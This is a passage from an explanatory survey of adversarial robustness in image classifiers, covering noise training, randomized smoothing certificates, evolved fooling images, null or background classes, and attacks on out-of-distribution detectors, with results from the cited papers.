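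Goodfellow and colleagues tested training with random noise on MNIST. An ordinary network mislabelled 89.4% of gradient-sign images with ε = 0.25. After training with a random +ε or −ε added to every pixel, the error rate was 86.2%. With noise drawn evenly from the range between −ε and ε, it was 90.4%. Adversarial training, which in effect searches the noisy versions of a picture for one with a high loss, lowered the error rate to 17.9%. They point out that random noise has zero average effect on any linear score and often lowers the loss.

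Ordinary networks also tolerate a lot of noise already, so noisy pictures give training few errors to correct. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to MNIST digits with a standard deviation of 1, which is as large as the full range from black to white. People can hardly read the results, but the classifier still labelled 51% of them correctly. It labelled none correctly after adversarial changes with an average size of about 0.06.

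### The linear explanation and a test of it

Goodfellow and colleagues extended their explanation of adversarial images from linear classifiers to neural networks, arguing that these networks are vulnerable because they are too close to linear. Designers prefer parts that behave linearly because such parts make training easier. One example is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Even when units have a curved response, designers tune them to work mostly where the curve is nearly straight.

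The main evidence in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" that deep networks behave almost linearly is how well a single step along the sign of the gradient fools them. That step is the best possible attack on a linear score, but it has no obvious reason to work on a strongly curved one. On MNIST, it raised a linear classifier's error rate on 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. On CIFAR-10, with ε at 0.1 on rescaled pixel values, it made a deep network mislabel 87% of the pictures, with an average confidence of 96.6% in the wrong labels.

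Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, directly tested the assumption that a network is linear around a picture. A ReLU network is exactly linear in pieces, and its gradient changes only where a unit switches on or off. Their algorithm follows a straight line through the space of pictures and finds every point where the network passes from one linear piece to the next. They used it to trace the line from a test picture to its gradient-sign adversarial version. If the network were linear around the picture, the line would stay within one piece.

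The line crossed many pieces. On MNIST, it crossed more per unit of length than a line in a random direction did, with a median ratio of 1.36. Different pieces can have nearly the same slope, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original picture with the gradients along the line, and found an average difference of more than 250%. Networks trained for robustness had up to five times fewer pieces along such lines than ordinary networks.

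These results refute the claim that a picture and its adversarial version lie on one linear piece. The distinction between random and worst-case changes still holds, because it requires only a direction in which small effects add up. Robust networks have fewer linear pieces, which counts against the idea that networks are too linear, although a linear function with a gentle slope is hard to attack.

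### Errors in noise and the distance to the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, compared how often a network mislabels noisy copies of a picture with how far the picture is from the nearest error. They found that networks do resemble linear classifiers in how these two measurements are related.

For a linear classifier, one of these numbers determines the other. Suppose that all pictures beyond a flat boundary at distance d are errors. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and this part is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation σ. The noisy copy is an error if that number exceeds d. If this happens with probability μ, then

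d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

With an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23, from the clean picture. The formula gives the same distance for any number of pixels, but the noise gets longer as the number of pixels grows. Its length is about σ√n, which is 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 39 for a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels. A classifier that mislabels 1% of these larger pictures under this noise should therefore have an error about 170 times closer to the clean picture than the noisy pictures are.

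To test this on neural networks, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network mislabelled 1% of the noisy copies of each test picture. They then used projected gradient descent to search for the error nearest to the picture. The distance was close to the formula's prediction for most pictures in both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The prediction was least accurate for an adversarially trained network, whose errors were farther away than predicted.

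They conclude that the number of errors networks make in noise is enough to explain adversarial images, without assuming a strangely shaped boundary. The formula's predictions are only approximate for single pictures. For example, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. From that rate, the formula puts the nearest poodle error at a distance of 0.25, and an attack found one at 0.19. But an attack that could choose any wrong label found an error only 0.024 away.

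The formula for clean pictures is only an observation about existing networks, because errors could in principle lie in a shell far from the picture and still be common in noise. A theorem about noisy pictures, however, holds for every classifier. If a share μ of the noisy copies of a picture are errors, at least half of all the noisy copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Flat boundaries reach this limit exactly, and the networks that Ford and colleagues tested were already close to it.

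The formula also implies that noise training brings slow progress, because even a large cut in the error rate moves the nearest error only slightly farther away. Reducing the error rate at σ = 0.1 from 1% to 0.1% increases the distance to the nearest error only from 0.23 to 0.31. Ford and colleagues calculate that even at σ = 0.6 the error rate in noise would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest error to be more than 5 away. Real networks have far higher error rates. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of σ = 0.15 correctly labelled 99.9% of its noisy training pictures but only 77.5% of noisy test pictures.

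### What noise training gained and lost

Ford and colleagues also tested noise-trained networks on pictures with 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, fog and low contrast. During training they drew a new noise level for each picture, up to 0.4 for ImageNet and 0.1 for the CIFAR-10 network shown here. The table gives the percentage of pictures each network labelled correctly, averaged over five severity levels.

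| Damage | ImageNet, ordinary training | ImageNet, noise training | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise (as in a dark photograph) | 38.7 | 67.5 | 59.3 | 91.8 |
| JPEG compression | 56.2 | 63.6 | 77.2 | 90.0 |
| Fog | 60.0 | 54.0 | 90.4 | 71.5 |
| Low contrast | 45.2 | 39.0 | 92.2 | 58.9 |
| Average over all kinds tested | 45.0 | 52.6 | 76.3 | 81.2 |

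Training with noise improved accuracy most on noisy pictures and reduced it on foggy and low-contrast ones. At the most severe loss of contrast, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 86% with ordinary training and 19% with noise training. Accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures fell only from 75.9% to 74.2%. With the maximum noise level raised to 0.4, the CIFAR-10 network's average accuracy over all kinds of damage was 74.7%, lower than with ordinary training.

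Noise training also moved the nearest adversarial errors farther away, but less than adversarial training did. Ford and colleagues call the improvement moderate.

Training on noise can make a network robust to only a narrow range of noisy pictures. The noise-trained ImageNet network correctly labelled 57% of pictures with the heaviest Gaussian noise but only 10% of JPEG copies of those noisy pictures, although people can hardly tell the two apart.

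Ford and colleagues suggest checking new defences by measuring errors on noisy images. They tested several defences that other researchers had already broken, and none made fewer of these errors than an undefended network. However, the check can be misleading. An adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small adversarial changes, apparently by rounding every pixel to black or white, but labelled only 78% of digits correctly in noise of σ = 0.3, compared with 97% for an ordinary network.

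### Voting over noisy copies

Noise training becomes much more useful if the classifier also uses noise when it labels a picture. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, analysed a method that does this. Randomised smoothing starts with any classifier f. To label a picture x, it makes many noisy copies, lets f label each one and returns the most common label. The ideal version of this smoothed classifier is

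g(x) = the label c with the highest probability that f(x + noise) = c

Cohen and colleagues proved that an attacker cannot change this label with a small enough change to the picture. Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common label, and suppose it is more than one half. Then g gives the same label to every picture within a Euclidean distance of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

This distance, R, is the certified radius. If σ is 0.5 and 99% of noisy copies receive the label "school bus", R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. If only 90% do, R is about 0.64.

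The proof works by finding the classifier f that is easiest to attack. An attacker who moves the picture by δ also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all classifiers that label a share p_A of the original cloud "school bus", the one that loses the most "school bus" votes after the move has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Its share of votes for "school bus" falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − |δ|/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Every such classifier therefore keeps more than half its votes for "school bus" as long as |δ| is less than R.

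This is the half-space formula of Ford and colleagues, but here it gives a guarantee instead of an estimate. For an ordinary network, a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1 suggests an error about 0.23 away, whereas the smoothed classifier is guaranteed to have no error within 0.23 if 99% of the copies receive the correct label.

Voting doesn't make every classifier more robust. Cohen and colleagues show that a linear classifier with two classes gives the same labels after smoothing, and that the certified radius equals the distance to its boundary. Voting would therefore not improve robustness in the example with texture spread over 3,072 pixel values. Voting helps when the boundary of f is irregular and comes close to a picture in only a few directions, because few votes come from those directions.

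The classifier f still has to label noisy pictures well. In high dimensions, noisy pictures hardly overlap with clean ones, so there is no reason to expect a network trained only on clean pictures to label noisy ones correctly. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained f with the same amount of noise as in the vote. Training with a different amount gave worse results, especially when the amount was smaller.

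A computer cannot calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so it must estimate it from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a value that p_A exceeds with 99.9% confidence, so each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The sample size also limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ, even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label.

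Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. Labelling a picture without calculating a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the classifier declined to answer for 12% of the pictures because the vote was too close. An attacker can exploit this rule with a change slightly smaller than the true radius, which cannot make another label win but can bring the vote so close to a tie that the classifier declines to answer.

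### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. It is a lower limit on accuracy under any attack of that size, whereas robust accuracy is usually an upper limit.

Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test pictures at a radius of 0.5. Adding more noise let them certify pictures at larger radii but made the classifier less accurate on unaltered pictures. With a noise level of σ = 0.25, the classifier labelled 67% of unaltered pictures correctly, but they could not certify any pictures at a radius of 1. With σ = 1, they could certify 12% of pictures at a radius of 3, but accuracy on unaltered pictures was only 44%.

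Later work used two networks, a denoiser that removes the noise from each copy and an ordinary classifier that labels the result. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used a diffusion model as the denoiser. A diffusion model is trained to remove noise from pictures, and people mostly use it to generate new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it in many steps. Carlini and colleagues instead chose the step whose noise level matched σ and had the model estimate the clean picture in one pass. This was faster than running all the steps, and classifiers were more accurate on the results, possibly because the repeated steps add details that were not in the original.

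The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent. The column for the best earlier method gives the highest figure at each radius among the smoothing methods that Carlini and colleagues list. The second column gives the largest change an attacker could make to every value of a 224 × 224 colour picture at once without exceeding the radius.

| Certified radius | Equal change to every value, in steps of 1/255 | Cohen and colleagues | Best earlier method | Carlini and colleagues |
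|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 49 | 57.0 | 71.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.66 | 37 | 44.6 | 54.3 |
| 1.5 | 0.99 | 29 | 39.8 | 38.1 |
| 2.0 | 1.31 | 19 | 30.4 | 29.5 |
| 3.0 | 1.97 | 12 | 23.4 | 13.1 |

Carlini and colleagues did not retrain the classifier or the denoiser. Their ImageNet classifier labels 88.6% of clean pictures correctly without added noise, and 82.8% as part of the smoothed system at the noise level that works best for a radius of 0.5. Part of the gain over earlier methods may come from using networks trained on more pictures. The system still depends on training with noise, but the denoiser received that training rather than the classifier.

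Like PixelDefend, this method purifies a picture before classifying it, but no adaptive attack can defeat a correct certificate. Cohen and colleagues' proof holds for any function f, including a denoiser followed by a classifier, so the certificate holds even if the attacker knows how the denoiser works.

The main weakness is that the certificates cover only small changes. Changing every value in a 224 × 224 colour picture by 8/255 produces a Euclidean distance of 12.2, four times the largest radius in the table. A radius of 0.5 doesn't even cover a change of one brightness step in every value. The certificates allow larger changes to individual values if fewer values change. A radius of 1 covers a change of 8 steps in each of 1,000 values, or of all 255 steps in a single value.

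Higher resolution doesn't solve this problem. Cohen and colleagues prove that doubling a picture's width and height makes it possible to double the certified radius, because a classifier can average each block of four pixels and so tolerate twice as much noise. But changing every value by the same amount also produces twice the Euclidean length in the larger picture, so the certificate still covers the same change per value.

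### Certified results in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly improved how the classifier handles denoised pictures and reduced the computation required. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, point out that a denoiser never estimates the noise perfectly, so the classifier receives the clean picture plus σ times the estimation error. This picture may lie outside the distribution the classifier was trained for. They search for noise that leads to a high classification loss after denoising and train the classifier on the resulting pictures. They report the highest certified accuracy to date on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for changes measured by Euclidean distance. Training with random noise alone was again less effective than training with noise chosen to cause errors.

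Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, replaced the two networks with one. They trained it to produce similar internal representations for versions of a picture with slightly different amounts of noise, and then to label noisy pictures. Its certified accuracy on ImageNet was on average 5.3% higher than with Carlini and colleagues' method, and up to 11.6% higher at large radii, with about one eighty-fifth of the computation. Some diffusion methods are even slower than Carlini and colleagues'. In Lei and colleagues' measurements, one that runs many denoising steps for each copy took 52 minutes to certify a single ImageNet picture.

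*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also builds on diffusion denoisers but varies the noise level between pictures. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) makes certification nearly ten times faster by calculating the effect of noise on a linear approximation of the network. It reports 81.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 3, compared with 29.2% for an earlier method. This radius limits the sum of the changes to pixel values, so the figure isn't comparable with the Euclidean ones above. With a total of 3, an attacker can change only about 96 of the 3,072 values by 8/255.

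*LipNeXt* (2026) argues that a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high where security is critical, and that reducing it requires even more noisy copies. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) says that methods with certificates are often slow at test time or do worse against actual attacks than adversarially trained networks.

None of these methods addresses fooling images. Noise training keeps the label "school bus" on a picture even when σ is so large that little of the bus is visible, so it trains the network to label pictures that are nearly static. A certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same within the radius, whatever the picture shows. If a network labels static and almost all noisy copies of it "lion", randomised smoothing will certify the static as a lion. Training has to include noise images as examples of something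 other than the real classes for a network to learn to reject static.

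## Adding a class for images that are not pictures of anything

Goodfellow and colleagues describe a class for non-pictures as the traditional remedy for static and similar inputs. Nguyen and colleagues tested this remedy in 2014 by making thousands of fooling images, training a network to put them in a class of their own, and trying to fool the retrained network.

### Evolving images that fool a network

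Most of the fooling images came from an evolutionary algorithm that stored the best image found so far for each class. At each step, it randomly altered a stored image and ran the network on the result. If the network gave the new image higher confidence for any class than it had given that class's stored image, the new image replaced the stored one. This search needs neither the network's gradient nor any real pictures.

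Nguyen and colleagues encoded the images in two ways. In the pixel-by-pixel method, every pixel value was a separate number. The images began as static, and each number initially had a 10% chance of changing at each mutation. In the other method, a small pattern-generating network computed the brightness or colour of each pixel from its horizontal and vertical position, and mutation changed that network's connections, weights and functions. A single function affects the whole image, so these images have symmetries and repeated motifs. For example, a bell-shaped function of the horizontal position makes the left half mirror the right.

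Within 200 generations, both methods produced images that looked nothing like handwritten digits. A digit classifier with an error rate of 0.94% labelled them as digits with a median confidence of 99.99%. AlexNet was harder to fool with the method that changes individual pixels. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence across the 1,000 ImageNet classes was only 21.6%, although 45 classes had images with at least 99%. With the pattern-generating method, the median reached 88.1% in 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence on real photographs that it labelled correctly was 86.7%, so a confidence threshold could not have separated the generated patterns from the photographs.

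Many of the evolved images contained features of their class. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. Some images repeated these features many times, and removing the extra copies often slightly lowered the network's confidence. Nguyen and colleagues infer that the network had learned small and medium-sized features more than the overall shape of objects. A classifier only has to separate its classes from one another, so the region it assigns to "starfish" can be far larger than the region that images of starfish occupy. An image deep inside the assigned region gets high confidence however odd it looks.

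Different networks partly shared these weaknesses. Two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same label to 64% of the images evolved against either one, though both had at least 99% confidence in only 6%. Averaging the outputs of three networks with different designs did not prevent fooling. In 4,000 generations, evolution still found images with at least 90% average confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

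### Retraining on the evolved images

For the digit classifier, Nguyen and colleagues added an eleventh class with 6,000 pattern-generated images, about as many as each digit had. They trained a new network on the enlarged set, evolved images against it, added 1,000 of these to the eleventh class and trained again. They repeated this until they had trained 15 networks, counting the original. For the last network, the eleventh class held 19,000 of the 79,000 training images.

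The retraining did not make the digit classifier harder to fool. Evolution still produced images that the first retrained network classified with 99.99% confidence. The median confidence for evolved images dropped to 72.5% for the fourth network and 76.1% for the seventh, but it rose again each time and was 99.15% for the fifteenth. Accuracy on real digits hardly changed.

The same approach appeared to work on ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues gave AlexNet a 1,001st class with 9,000 evolved images, about seven times as many as a typical ImageNet class. When they evolved new images against the retrained network, its median confidence was 11.7%, down from 88.1%. Its error rate on the original classes stayed at 42.6%. But the retraining did not prevent fooling unless the new class was over-represented.

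To find out what the retrained network had learned, they tested it on 70 images from PicBreeder, a website where visitors breed pictures by choosing the ones they like. The same kind of pattern-generating network draws these images, but people can recognise and name them. The retrained network put 45 of the 70 in the new class, although it had never seen images like them.

This suggests that the network had learned to recognise the generator's style. Nguyen and colleagues draw the same conclusion, and suspect that retraining failed on digits because pattern-generated images are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten strokes. A classifier that relies on style will reject a recognisable drawing if it has the generator's style, and may accept a meaningless image in a different style.

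The drop to 11.7% is weak evidence that the network could reject fooling images in general, because the new images came from the same kind of generator as the training images. Nguyen and colleagues had also fooled the original AlexNet with pixel-by-pixel evolution and with gradient ascent. Gradient ascent starts from a nearly uniform image and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the network's confidence. It had produced mostly unrecognisable images that AlexNet classified with 99.99% confidence. Nguyen and colleagues do not report testing the retrained network on images from either method.

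In their results, AlexNet was hardest to fool on cats and dogs, which make up an unusually large share of ImageNet's classes. The many cat and dog pictures may have led the network to learn these animals more thoroughly. Alternatively, an image that scores highly for one breed of spaniel may also score highly for several others, so that the softmax layer divides the confidence between them. In the second case, adding classes would lower the confidence without the network learning any more about dogs.

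### Static without evolution

Goodfellow and colleagues found that fooling simple classifiers did not require evolving images. They drew each pixel value at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and counted an error whenever a network gave any class a probability above one half. A maxout network, which is made of linear pieces, made errors on 98.35% of 10,000 such images after training on MNIST, with an average confidence of 92.8%. With a separate yes-or-no output for each digit, it still made errors on 68%. On CIFAR-10, a similar network had an error rate of 93.4%.

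The networks assigned plain noise to only some of the classes. The digit network classified 45% of its errors as "5" and none as "8", and the CIFAR-10 network classified half of its errors as "frog" and none as "airplane". To get a particular label, Goodfellow and colleagues added one gradient-sign step towards it. This worked on the first try for every attempt at "frog" or "truck" and for about a quarter of the attempts at "airplane", the hardest class. An attacker could therefore get any label by trying a few noise images.

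They then trained a maxout network that made no errors on plain noise and lost no accuracy on clean pictures. A noise image changed by one gradient-sign step could still fool it. As with noise added to pictures, training on random examples prevented errors on random examples but not on those an attacker would choose.

Their explanation is that a linear score becomes more extreme with distance from the training data. The MNIST test exaggerates this effect, because about two thirds of the noise values lay outside the 0 to 1 range of its pixels. A simple linear classifier made errors on 59.8% of the noise images. A radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored point, made none. But RBF units stop responding after many changes that leave an object recognisable, so they generalise poorly, and attempts to train deeper networks of such units gave high error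 rates even on the training data.

### Why confidence grows far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the distance effect also occurs in deep ReLU networks. When all the values of almost any input x are multiplied by a growing number α, the network's confidence in one of the classes approaches 100%.

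The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network consists of a finite number of linear pieces. Each piece covers a convex region, so a straight line that leaves a region can never re-enter it. The line from zero through x must therefore end up in one region and stay there. In that region the score of each class k has the form

f_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k and a_k no longer change. Unless two classes have identical weights v_k, almost any x favours one class over all the others, and the lead of that class grows in proportion to α. Suppose there are two classes and the lead is 0.2α. The softmax layer turns this into a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−0.2α)), which is 55% for α = 1, 88% for α = 10 and 99.995% for α = 50.

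Hein and colleagues conclude that no rule based on the network's confidence can catch all such inputs. Dividing every score by a constant before the softmax layer, a common way to make networks less confident, only means that α has to be larger. Rejecting low-confidence inputs fails for the same reason. By contrast, they prove that an RBF network gives all classes nearly equal probabilities far from the data.

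The theorem is compatible with adding a non-picture class, because that class could be the one with the highest confidence far from the data. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to images, because their pixel values are limited, but this limit gives little protection in practice. Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise by the smallest factor that gave 99.9% confidence, typically 1.5 for their MNIST network and 8.1 for their CIFAR-10 network, and then capped all values at the ordinary maximum. On four datasets, ordinary networks still had more than 95% confidence in at least 98.7% of the resulting images.

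### Training against the worst noise nearby

Hein and colleagues also proposed a training method, which asks for equal probabilities on noise instead of adding a class. Half of each training batch consists of ordinary pictures and the other half of noise images. To make the noise less uniform, they scramble the pixels of real pictures or draw new values at random, then blur the result and restore its contrast. For each noise image z, the training program searches for the image u within a budget ε of z in which the network is most confident, and lowers the confidence there. The full objective is

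average of J(x, y) over pictures + average over noise images z of max log p(u), with u within ε of z

where p(u) is the highest class probability that the network gives to u. With ten classes, the second term is smallest when every class has a probability of 10%.

They compared this method with ordinary training and with a simpler version that used the noise images unaltered. The test attack ran for 200 steps, five times as many as in training, with the same large budget of 0.3 of the brightness range. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results, with average confidence in per cent.

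| Training | Test error | Noise | Attacked noise | Photographs of house numbers | Photographs from CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.87 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 76.4 |
| With noise images | 8.87 | 10.0 | 98.5 | 32.7 | 76.1 |
| With the worst image near each noise image | 8.44 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 26.3 | 76.4 |

Training on unaltered noise solved the problem for unaltered noise, but for almost none of the images near it. Training on the worst images found near the noise solved it for both, without increasing test error. The results were similar for house numbers and CIFAR-100. MNIST was the only dataset on which training on unaltered noise also protected against the attack.

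Hein and colleagues computed new images against the current network at every training step, as adversarial training does. In the digit experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the fooling images used to retrain each network had all been made against earlier networks. This difference probably matters here, but the two tests are also not equally hard. The attack by Hein and colleagues had to stay within 0.3 of a noise image of a known kind, whereas the evolutionary search by Nguyen and colleagues could try any pattern its generator could draw.

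The last column of the table shows that noise is a limited stand-in for all unfamiliar images. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs of objects that are not in CIFAR-10's classes. None of the training methods lowered the network's confidence on these photographs or on photographs of classrooms. Training can therefore lower a network's confidence on blurred static without lowering it on photographs of unfamiliar objects.

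### Attacks that start from an unfamiliar picture

An attacker can start from such photographs. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) took out-of-distribution images, including photographs from other datasets, handwritten digits and plain noise, and altered them slightly until a classifier gave them a chosen label. The starting picture may be recognisable, but a classifier trained only on the ten CIFAR-10 classes should give it no label.

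Adversarial training protected networks much less when the attack started from images unlike their training data. One CIFAR-10 network was adversarially trained with a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. An attack with the same budget made it give a randomly chosen wrong label to 22.9% of CIFAR-10 test pictures, 44.9% of ImageNet photographs and 87.9% of noise images. For an adversarially trained digit network, the attack worked on 1.5% of digits and all the noise images. Both networks had been trained to keep the label of a slightly altered picture of a known class, but their training had not covered other inputs.

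The attack also worked on a commercial system whose weights were secret. Clarifai, a computer vision company, offered a service that sorted images into "safe" and four objectionable categories. Sehwag and colleagues altered 30 harmless images of digits, clothing and noise and got the service to place them in the objectionable categories with an average confidence of 70%. This took about 3,000 queries on average. They suggest that someone could use such images to flood human moderators with false alarms.

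They also combined adversarial training with a non-picture class, which they call a background class. Training used adversarial versions of both the CIFAR-10 pictures and a set of out-of-distribution pictures, and taught the network to put the latter in the extra class. With only 5,000 ImageNet photographs in that class, the attack's success on other ImageNet photographs fell from 44.9% to 7.4%. With 5,000 photographs from VOC12, another collection, it fell to 15.8%, so some of the protection carried over to a dataset the network had not trained on. Clean accuracy dropped by at most 1 percentage point with one extra dataset and by 3.1 points with four.

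This is the strongest result for a non-picture class among these experiments, but the measure is lenient. It counts an attack as successful only if the network chooses the attacker's label. If the network assigns an altered ImageNet photograph to another real class, the attack counts as failed, although the network should have rejected the image. The share of altered photographs that the network did not put in the background class may therefore be higher than 7.4%. Sehwag and colleagues say that the main difficulty is making a network robust to all out-of-distribution inputs, since any training set can contain only some of them.

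*HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) describes a later extension of this approach called ATOM, which also trains an extra class on attacked out-of-distribution pictures. Like the method of Hein and colleagues, ATOM attacks only the unfamiliar pictures during training, so an attacker can still alter a picture of a known class until the network rejects it. Another extension, ALOE, attacks both familiar and unfamiliar pictures during training.

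HALO does the same but splits the objective into separate terms for accuracy on clean pictures and stability under attack. It also trains on pictures altered by twice the usual amount, which it labels with the help of an ordinary network. This is meant to keep the network being trained from becoming insensitive to changes larger than the budget. Lyons Keenan and colleagues measure detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random familiar picture as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gives 100%. HALO's average AUROC was 3.15 points higher than the next best method's without an attack and 5.44 points higher when the attacker altered both familiar and unfamiliar pictures.

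### Detectors under attack

An out-of-distribution detector can serve the same purpose as a non-picture class without adding a class to the classifier. It computes a familiarity score for each image, usually from the outputs or internal activity of an existing classifier, and rejects images with low scores. Many detectors require no retraining. But many attacks raise the classifier's confidence, so a detector that treats high confidence as a sign of familiarity can miss them.

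Sehwag and colleagues showed this with ODIN, a detector that first alters each picture slightly to raise the network's confidence, because confidence tends to rise more for familiar pictures. They set it to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures. Before any attack, it detected more than 78% of the pictures from each out-of-distribution dataset. After an attack with a budget of 8, it missed between 69% and 82% of the photographs and digits, and with a budget of 16 it missed at least 97%. It still rejected nearly all the attacked noise images on one network, but it missed almost all of them on another.

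Recent detectors use the stability of a classifier's confidence as well as the confidence itself. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) observes that small changes to a picture alter confidence less in familiar pictures than in unfamiliar ones. Its method, PRO, searches for a small change that lowers the confidence and uses the lowered value as the score.

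Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, attacked PRO and several other detectors and proposed a method of their own, ROSS. It makes 25 noisy copies of a picture, computes an existing familiarity score for each and takes the median, m. It also measures how much the scores vary, as the median distance d from m. If m exceeds a threshold t, which 95% of familiar pictures do, ROSS adds a bonus for stability:

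score = t + (m − t)(1 + λ/d)

Otherwise the score is m. The constant λ sets the size of the bonus. The threshold prevents ROSS from giving the bonus to unfamiliar pictures whose scores are stable but low.

The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, of five detectors under attacks with a budget of 8/255. The attacker alters either unfamiliar pictures so that the detector accepts them or familiar pictures so that it rejects them. The boundary-distance detector estimates how far a picture is from the places where the network's label would change.

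| Detector | CIFAR-10, unfamiliar pictures altered | CIFAR-10, familiar pictures altered | CIFAR-100, unfamiliar pictures altered | CIFAR-100, familiar pictures altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 3.8 | 27.9 | 5.7 | 18.5 |
| ODIN | 5.6 | 24.8 | 10.9 | 4.8 |
| Boundary distance | 17.9 | 35.5 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| PRO with boundary distance | 19.6 | 54.1 | 9.3 | 15.2 |
| ROSS with boundary distance | 58.8 | 59.1 | 44.7 | 42.6 |

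Most of these figures are far below 50%, which means the attack made unfamiliar pictures look more familiar than familiar ones. ROSS did much better than the others, but was only slightly better than guessing on CIFAR-10 and worse than guessing on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, it accepted 82% of the altered unfamiliar pictures when set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

More noise in the copies makes ROSS more robust and less accurate. With another familiarity score and a noise level of 0.025, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 91.2% without an attack and 18.9% when the attacker altered unfamiliar pictures. The figures were 84.7% and 54.3% at a noise level of 0.1, and 58.8% and 50.5% at 0.25.

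These attacks targeted the underlying familiarity score, not the complete ROSS score. Stoica and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack on the complete score and found that attack weaker, but they report this for only one setting, with five noisy copies and a budget of 4/255. They say adversarially trained defences such as ATOM and ALOE may still be better against stronger attacks.

Detectors also miss most altered pictures of known classes. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 16 detectors could tell attacked pictures from clean ones. When the attack was projected gradient descent with a budget of 4/255 on an ImageNet network, 12 of the 16 had an AUROC below 6%, which means they usually scored attacked pictures as more typical of the known classes than clean ones.

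Two detectors did well on this test, scoring 95% and almost 100%. Both measure how far the network's internal activity is from the average for a class, and give more weight to directions in which that activity normally varies little. This fits earlier evidence that attacks push pictures in directions of low variance. But against DeepFool's small changes, the better of the two fell to 49%, no better than guessing. Neither attack was designed to evade the detectors.

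## Sending perturbed pictures to a reject class

Some researchers have proposed using a non-picture class as a reject option for altered pictures too, so that a classifier labels a perturbed school bus "none of these" instead of "ostrich". *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for inputs the classifier is likely to get wrong, from novelty rejection, for inputs very unlike the training data. Rejecting altered buses this way treats them as novel, so the proposal assumes they lie outside the training distribution.

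### Classes that fill the whole space

Roos (2020), in *Utilizing a Null Class to Restrict Decision Spaces*, attributes adversarial vulnerability partly to requiring a network to give every input one of N labels. A child who has learned to tell squares from diamonds can say that a circle is neither, but the network has to divide the whole space of possible pictures among its N classes, although real pictures occupy only a tiny part of it. The regions of different classes therefore border each other, and a border can pass very close to a real picture. An extra class, which Roos calls the null class, could fill the space between the other classes.

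Roos illustrated this with three-pixel pictures, so the space of all possible pictures is a cube. A "down ramp" is a pair of neighbouring pixels with brightness 2/3 and 1/3, and an "up ramp" is a pair with 1/3 and 2/3. A ramp occupies either the left two pixels or the right two, and the remaining pixel is black. Each training picture is one of these four patterns with a random number between −0.05 and 0.05 added to each pixel's brightness. Such pictures fill about 0.2% of the cube.

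When a small network was trained only on ramps, it labelled every point in the cube "up" or "down", and the "up" region came close to real down ramps. Roos then replaced half the training pictures with noise labelled "null", drawing each value uniformly from 0 to 1. After 30 rounds of 1,000 pictures, the regions for the two ramps had shrunk to fit tightly around the real ramps. Turning one kind of ramp into the other was then almost the only way for an attacker to get a wrong ramp label.

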